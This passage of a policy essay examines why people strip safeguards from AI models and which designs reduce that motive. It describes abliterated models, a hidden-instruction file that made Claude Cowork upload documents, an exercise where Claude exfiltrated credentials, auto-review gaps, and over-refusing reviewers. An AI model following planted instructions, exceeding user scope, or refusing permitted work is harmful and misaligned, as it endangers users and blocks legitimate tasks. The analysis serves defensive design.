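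A better test is whom the restriction protects. Removing a restriction is easier to justify if it mainly shields an authority from criticism than if it blocks answers that would give someone the means to hurt another person. By this test, people may reasonably remove a ban on discussing Taiwan or writing a fictional murder, but not a limit on producing working malware or sexual images of real people.

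The test isn't politically neutral. A Chinese official might say that talk of Taiwanese independence could lead to a war, so restricting it protects millions. One answer is to count only harm that the text directly helps someone cause, not harm that might follow from changing people's opinions. That is a fairly standard liberal view of free speech, and people who reject it will draw the line elsewhere. This narrower test also gives uncertain results for terrorist propaganda, which works by persuasion, and for information about suicide methods, where the person at risk is the user.

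Even someone who accepts the test should prefer a targeted change to a general one. Perplexity targeted a list of political subjects, whereas an abliterated model rarely refuses anything. Studies of uncensored models can hide this difference. Some of Sokhansanj's test requests were unsafe only under Chinese rules, so a model could score higher on compliance by criticising Beijing or by helping with a crime. Perplexity's own test measured evasiveness on sensitive subjects, so we can't tell from it whether the altered model still refused to help with weapons.

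### Companies that sell unrestricted models

Perplexity had a business reason to remove the censorship as well as a political one, because a search engine that evades questions about China is a worse product. For other companies, the lack of refusals is itself the selling point. The clearest example is Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto that launched an altered version of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* suggests that the company is targeting developers annoyed by cautious models, especially Anthropic's Fable 5.

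The company's home page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, is aimed at security teams, content moderators, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors. On it, the company complains of "refusal theater that blocks legitimate work". But the same page also advertises a product that can refuse requests, with the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Customers write their own rules, and the system then allows, refuses, rewrites or redacts each request, or passes it to someone for review. In one of the company's examples, the system refuses to help a user harass a colleague.

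This is close to Hartford's composable alignment, with the customer's rules replacing the developer's. It suggests that many businesses would rather control safeguards than have none. *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, another of the company's pages, says that Abliteration bills the policy controls separately, so customers pay for a model without refusals and then pay more to restore some of them.

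The rules a customer sets can restrain its employees and users, but not a customer who wants to commit a crime. Restraining that customer depends on Abliteration's own limits, which are few. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that the company's models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, but that TechCrunch found they agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

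Abliteration keeps some limits, which it would have no reason to do if users alone were responsible for what they did with a tool. The limits cover descriptions of self-harm but not pathogens, which could kill far more people. Legal risk and bad publicity therefore explain the choice better than a wish to prevent the worst harm, although the company hasn't given either as its reason. Hartford likewise wrote of OpenAI in 2023 that alignment gives a company political, legal and public-relations protection.

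Abliteration also says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, yet it promises customers that by default it won't retain their data. A security team has good reason to want that, since its requests may describe a client's security weaknesses. But without records, the company would struggle to investigate a complaint about something a customer did last month.

On 23 October 2026 Abliteration released a cheaper model, which it said was for "defenders" among others. Programmers were then rushing to repair two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites. Wright criticised the timing, because attackers could use the model too. Defenders did urgently need capable tools that week, so the company's argument had some merit. But the company had no way to sell to defenders without also selling to attackers, and its home page invites any visitor to sign up and try the model free.

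10a Labs found that Venice.ai offered 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford. Venice.ai charged $0.50 per million input tokens for an uncensored role-play model and $0.20 for a general uncensored one. The separate role-play model suggests that Venice.ai expects many customers to want entertainment, though the price difference may reflect what the models cost to run. Nous Research, another AI company, offers refusal removal as an optional function of its AI agent.

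A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and the other side has commercial motives too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed Huang's letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are closed, did not. All of these companies might sincerely believe in their positions, but the way they make money makes those positions less surprising.

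### How many downloaders share these views

Hartford and Weidmann have had an unusual influence on the supply of uncensored models, Hartford through a widely used family of models and Weidmann through his tool. But a popular program offers Hartford's models by default, so a developer can choose one without having heard of his essay, let alone agreeing with it.

Some ordinary users hold these views. In *Access to uncensored and/or abliterated AI models*, a customer of the search company Kagi asked it to offer uncensored models and called the alternative paternalistic. The customer also argued that restricted models give the public a false sense of safety, because people can't see what the technology can do. That argument doesn't appear in Hartford's essay, but it resembles the worry of the early jailbreakers who wanted to expose weak safeguards.

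The comments under Hartford's essay are more mixed. One reader thanked him for helping with research, and another wanted an uncensored model for programming. A third dismissed the whole argument and told him, "we know you just wanna erp" (erotic role-play). Hartford had openly listed "sexy stories and the lulz" among his reasons for making the models, along with science and freedom.

Nobody has measured how many downloaders act on principle. Researchers could find out by asking users of uncensored models whether they would switch to an ordinary model that answered all their usual questions but still refused to help with weapons. Those who only wanted answers should say yes, while those who object to anyone else setting limits should say no, even if they have never asked about a weapon.

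## Safeguards that users have less reason to remove

Someone who removes a safeguard because it slows work or blocks harmless requests should be willing to keep one that interferes less. Machinery standards already require designers to reduce the motive for defeating a guard, and some AI developers have begun to do the same. The best-documented case is the approval prompt in coding agents, where there are figures on how people bypassed the prompt and how well its replacements work.

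### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users developed approval fatigue within weeks, with those who saw more prompts paying less attention to each one.

By mid-2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. Nearly half had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and Anthropic considers many of these rules practically equivalent to approving everything.

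A careful reviewer would approve 97% of the agent's requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading. An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than a developer would, because they weren't working on their own projects.

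*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

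Telling developers about the dangers may not help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to approve actions without close review (61% compared with 67%).

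Users turn off approval prompts partly because the prompts tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a user may have to approve a setup script without seeing what it does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most products show only the raw command on a single line, and that a few let users approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people do use their judgement when they see something they can assess, though some of the rejected plans were probably just poor.

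### Sandboxes

In October 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two limits that the operating system enforces. The agent can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. If it tries to exceed either limit, the user gets a prompt.

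The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Someone who had been answering 200 a day, at five seconds each, would go from spending about 17 minutes a day on them to under three. The sandbox's limits also apply when the user isn't paying attention to the prompts.

However, Anthropic counted how many prompts appeared, not how many people switched them off. In mid-2026, months after the sandbox appeared, a quarter of sessions still started without permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests one reason, describing sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance". Users have to configure each new capability, and some tasks need wider access to the network or the computer. A developer with such a task is in much the same position as the German machine operator whose set-up mode couldn't do the job.

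Sandboxes can also fail. Outsiders reported three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a file with hidden instructions made Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed this because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed these flaws, but isolation also kept customers' own security software from monitoring the agent, and that problem was harder to avoid.

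Even so, a sandbox protects against some attacks that no reviewer is likely to catch. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a task with a hidden harmful step. Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's request would have found nothing wrong, because the request included the theft. Blocking access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented the theft.

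### Automatic review

Anthropic's other replacement is a model that approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. The company announced this "auto mode" in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a configuration that handles health data, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

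In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the project without a check. For riskier actions, the reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and examines the action more carefully only if the first check flags it. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets ordinary prompts again.

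Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The quick check flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the careful check reduced that to 0.4%. But the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

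In the experiment with testers, automatic review blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both safeguards would have raised the total to 89.6%.

Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen different modes for different work. In an outside test of hidden malicious instructions, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so automatic review had little to prevent.

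None of this shows whether fewer people now switch off the checks. Anthropic published its figures before it changed the default, and there appear to be no later ones. Users who had already chosen another mode kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch. One customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Gusto's account is good evidence of why engineers bypass the checks, but it doesn't include how many stopped.

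The missing number matters. Suppose a quarter of sessions still run without checks, the rest use automatic review, and dangerous commands are equally common in both. Of every 1,000 dangerous commands, 250 would occur in unchecked sessions and go through. The reviewer would miss 11% of the other 750, or about 83. Three quarters of the commands that got through would come from unchecked sessions, so persuading those users to accept automatic review would do more good than making the review perfect for everyone else.

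Auto mode may be attractive enough for users to keep it on, because it removes most of the delay. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer model's processing, so they can't save money by turning auto mode off. It won't satisfy people who dislike having another model overrule them, and Anthropic advises careful human review for changes to important systems.

### Limits that nobody stated

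An independent test found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. On maintenance tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services, the reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. They also blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of permitted actions.

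The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different mistakes. Anthropic's testers saw commands that were clearly dangerous. In the test by Yang and colleagues, a user might ask an agent to delete old files from a set of projects without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own files, and the agent would then propose deleting a colleague's files. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that made the action wrong.

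Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify whose files, which software and which environment the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
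| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ from those in the original runs because the reviewers don't always make the same decision twice. When the agents repeated the maintenance tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These are best-case results, since Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key and a real user would forget some.

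A stronger reviewing model wasn't a reliable substitute. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code approved only one of 24 out-of-scope actions, compared with ten with the usual model. But Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests for a more careful check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions with Opus 5.5, up from 23 with the usual model. The safeguard itself was now over-refusing, which would give users a new reason to switch it off.

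### Rules that users write themselves

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a comparison of five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. Letting users set rules in advance might solve both problems.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who weren't software professionals. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action, one relied on automatic review, and one chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

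The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action and 54% for automatic review. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people didn't clearly save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules.

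People who approved each action in Yan's study caught far more than the 13.6% caught in Anthropic's experiment, even though they weren't professionals. They saw only 18 prompts, had practised on examples first, and judged actions involving everyday matters such as purchases and email. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged different actions, but it supports the idea that people can supervise an agent if the prompts are few and easy to understand.

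A narrower standing approval may work better than a general rule. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that offers to remember an approval within a boundary, such as one folder or one company's email addresses. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with an ordinary prompt. Such a permission stops the repeated questions without approving everything, but the study had 16 participants, too few to show how it would work in daily use.

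### Answers that withhold only the dangerous part

For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to a less disruptive prompt is a less disruptive refusal. OpenAI introduced one, which it calls a safe completion, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models were trained to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works badly when intent is unclear, particularly in biology and security, where a general answer may be safe even though a detailed one would help an attacker. OpenAI now trains models to produce a safe answer instead of deciding whether the user deserves one.

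OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing a public celebration or building explosives. A model that can only comply fully or refuse must guess the user's purpose. With safe completion, it could explain how professionals ignite fireworks safely and leave out details that would help someone make a bomb.

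Partial answers mainly reduce v, the loss from each wrong refusal in the decision rule. Someone who gets most of an answer has much less reason to look for a jailbreak than someone who gets none. But a chemist who needs the missing figure is no better off than after a full refusal, and a bomb-maker has as much motive to look for a jailbreak as before.

OpenAI reports that safe completion made its models safer and more helpful, especially on subjects that have both harmless and harmful uses. A year later, though, GPT-5.6 sol still refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in one of Jordan's tests. There appears to be no evidence on whether people attempted fewer jailbreaks after the change. A model should also tell users when it has left something out, because people in the partial-compliance experiment seemed unable to notice omissions.

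Kim and Kumar propose another way to reduce wrong refusals: training a model to think through the harmful interpretation of a request before it answers. On harmful requests, the training rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it rewards helpfulness. When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the whole response, the harmful reasoning kept growing and the answers to ordinary requests got worse. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved this.

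Their small model balanced safety against over-refusal better than other open models of its size. The method has a drawback for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning, which may contain some of the harmful material that the final answer leaves out.

### Wider access for verified professionals

Some professionals need more than a partial answer, and verified access gives them a model with fewer restrictions once they prove their identity or profession. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and security safeguards, is available to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for security work.

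*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes extending the idea to all AI systems. Anyone could use limited educational models anonymously. Researchers and businesses would have to register and identify themselves to use more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, and their activity would be recorded. A model's tier would depend on its abilities, autonomy, field, purpose and safety record. Independent bodies, not developers, would set the tiers. The proposal has no results yet.

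Checking applicants is difficult. Suppose 10,000 people apply for wider access and 100 of them intend harm. If the check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, it admits 9,405 legitimate users and ten malicious ones, and turns away 495 legitimate users. That is far better for professionals than a filter that blocks all 9,900 legitimate users. But admitting ten malicious users may be acceptable for security work and unacceptable for virology.

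Students, freelancers and people in countries whose institutions the developer doesn't recognise would probably be overrepresented among the 495 wrongly rejected people. They may find it harder to prove what they do than staff at a university or large company, whose employer can easily vouch for them. Those rejected would still have a reason to remove safeguards and might also resent being rejected. Dangerous users could also get access without false credentials, because a genuine biologist can have bad intentions and a criminal can take over a real customer's account.

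Some professionals may be reluctant to apply for verified access for privacy reasons, because a company that checks for misuse has to keep some record of their requests. If they run an uncensored model on their own computer, they don't have to apply and the company has no record of what they ask. Verified access therefore has to offer something better, such as a more capable model.

It isn't known whether approved users stop using jailbreaks or uncensored models. A developer could compare applicants who barely qualified with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. If jailbreak attempts fell only among the approved applicants, professional need was probably a real motive.

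### Adult settings and age checks

An adult setting would apply the same principle to sexual content. Once a user proved their age, the service would allow explicit stories about fictional adults.

The evidence for it is indirect. Sexual role-play is one of the uses that producers of uncensored models advertise most often, and the Replika users who lost erotic role-play wanted it back. But no published study appears to compare jailbreaks or downloads before and after a chatbot introduced such a setting.

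Age checks can discourage adults from using a service's adult setting. Many people would rather not connect an identity document to their sexual interests, and a leak could do lasting damage. Some adults have no suitable document, and a teenager may borrow a parent's. If the service estimates age from a person's face or behaviour instead, it will mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. An uncensored model on a home computer requires no age check, so an adult setting will attract only people who find the check less trouble than downloading a model.

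It also can't satisfy people who want what is still forbidden, such as the users who evaded one erotic service's ban on child sexual abuse or people who make sexual pictures of classmates or colleagues.

### Rules that organisations can set

Many wrong refusals happen because a developer writes one set of rules for very different customers. Developers can let each organisation adjust the rules while keeping a few limits that apply to everyone.

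Claude Code's automatic reviewer uses a fixed set of instructions from Anthropic to interpret an action and decide whether the user authorised it. An organisation can specify which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to make. By default the reviewer trusts only the project the agent is working on, so a company that adds its own storage and code repositories should see fewer needless blocks. Some limits apply whatever the organisation adds. For example, the reviewer should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, though a user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally.

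Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a pair of open-weight filter models from OpenAI that apply whatever policy a developer writes. The developer can change the policy without retraining the filter and can read its reasoning to find out why it blocked something. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but the developer can also write a policy that permits everything.

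Yang and colleagues' results are encouraging for this approach, because stating the limits reduced both kinds of error at once. An organisation may also write better rules than the participants in Yan's study, since it can give the job to someone who knows its systems. Wu and colleagues also found demand for such limits. When they asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible.

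Adjustable rules mainly help organisations whose needs differ from the developer's defaults. They may also satisfy some people who object on principle to a distant company making every decision. They do less for an employee who dislikes the employer's rules, because the employer has only replaced the developer as the authority. As with Abliteration's customers, only the fixed limits restrain a customer who wants to commit a crime.

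### Making removal harder or less useful

Redesigning a safeguard reduces what users gain by removing it. Developers of open-weight models can also make safeguards harder to remove or make the altered model less useful for causing harm.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data. In early research reported by NPR, a model less often gave information that could cause harm after content about biological weapons was removed from its training data. Abliteration can expose knowledge that a trained refusal hides, but there is much less to expose if the model never learned the material. In the decision rule, filtering lowers w, the loss from a rightly refused request, because removing the refusal no longer produces a useful answer.

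Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that few people need. It is much less suitable for cybersecurity, where repairing a flaw often takes the same knowledge as exploiting it. It can't make a model useless for fraud, because writing a convincing email is an ordinary skill. A user may also give the model a document that contains the missing information.

Tamper-resistant training aims to keep refusals in place when someone alters the weights, or to make the alteration damage the model's other abilities. Toh and Jain regard surviving hostile retraining as the test that matters for any open-weight release. Current models are far from passing it. Anthropic found, for example, that an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 refused almost nothing. Toh and Jain also cite research in which retraining on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, so a developer who only wants better legal summaries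 may remove some refusals by accident. Tamper resistance would help in that case, but giving users less reason to remove safeguards wouldn't, because the developer never intended to remove them.

Tamper-resistant training does less to prevent deliberate removal of safeguards because altered models can be copied. Suppose the training raises the cost of altering a model from $5 to $10,000. Most people who wanted to alter it themselves would give up. But if one producer pays the $10,000 and 50,000 people download the result, the cost is 20 cents per download. Unless something also prevents the producer from distributing the model, the training has to stop even the most determined producer.

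The International AI Safety Report, which NPR cites, suggests that platforms restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Hosting rules are meant to do this, but platforms have enforced them unevenly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when reporters sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual images of real people, the company removed only some of them. Stokel-Walker later found similarly uneven enforcement for models marketed for cyberattacks.

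A rule based on a model's purpose depends heavily on how its producer describes it, and the producer can delete the word "hacking" from the description without changing the model. A rule against all models that seldom refuse would be harder to evade, but it would also affect security researchers and novelists, and it would cover many base models that never had refusals to remove. Neither rule would apply to copies on other sites or private computers. Still, takedowns can make a model harder for casual users to find, and a platform has good reason to remove a tool that makes fake nude images of real people even if some copies remain elsewhere.

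### Why neither strategy replaces the other

Better-designed safeguards still block what criminals want to do, so the people most likely to cause serious harm would have nearly as much reason to remove them as before. Developers therefore can't rely only on reducing the motive for removal.

Making safeguards harder to remove does not reduce wrong refusals. If a model refuses to help a biologist with legitimate work, the biologist can switch to another model, including one with no safeguards. Apfeld and colleagues made a similar argument about machine guards. A safeguard that is hard to remove and often wrong might drive users to other models.

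Tamper resistance also makes bad restrictions last longer. If DeepSeek had trained its model to resist tampering, Perplexity might not have been able to remove the Chinese government's censorship. Because tamper resistance protects any restriction the developer chooses, it is easier to justify for a short list of severe harms, such as biological weapons, than for every topic a company would rather not discuss.

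The two strategies can reinforce each other. If fewer legitimate users need uncensored models, fewer people have a reason to make and improve them, and a platform can restrict the worst ones with less harm to legitimate users. This is plausible but untested. It would also take time, because existing uncensored models will remain available and many people are content with an older model.

The table matches each motive with the designs most likely to affect it. Evidence that a design works as intended is fairly common, but hardly any evidence shows that it leads people to remove fewer safeguards.

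| Motive | Most promising design | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of legitimate requests | Safe completions and more accurate filters | Moderate that answers improve; none on removal |
| Delay from filters and prompts | Sandboxes, automatic review and faster filters | Strong that interruptions fall; only anecdotes on removal |
| Cost | Cheaper filters, or no charge for safety checks | Moderate that costs fall; none on removal |
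| Principle | Rules that users or organisations can adjust | Weak, and no help to people who reject any outside limit |
| Curiosity | Harder removal, which may deter casual attempts | Weak; a challenge may attract some people |
| Sexual content | Adult settings, for fiction about invented adults | Indirect evidence of demand; none on removal |
| Professional need | Verified access and adjustable rules | Good evidence of the need in biology; none on removal |
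| Political restrictions | Changing the rules themselves | Good evidence that retraining can remove censorship; none on whether better rules prevent removal |
| Crime | Filtered training data, tamper resistance and hosting rules | Early evidence for filtering in biology; weak for the others |
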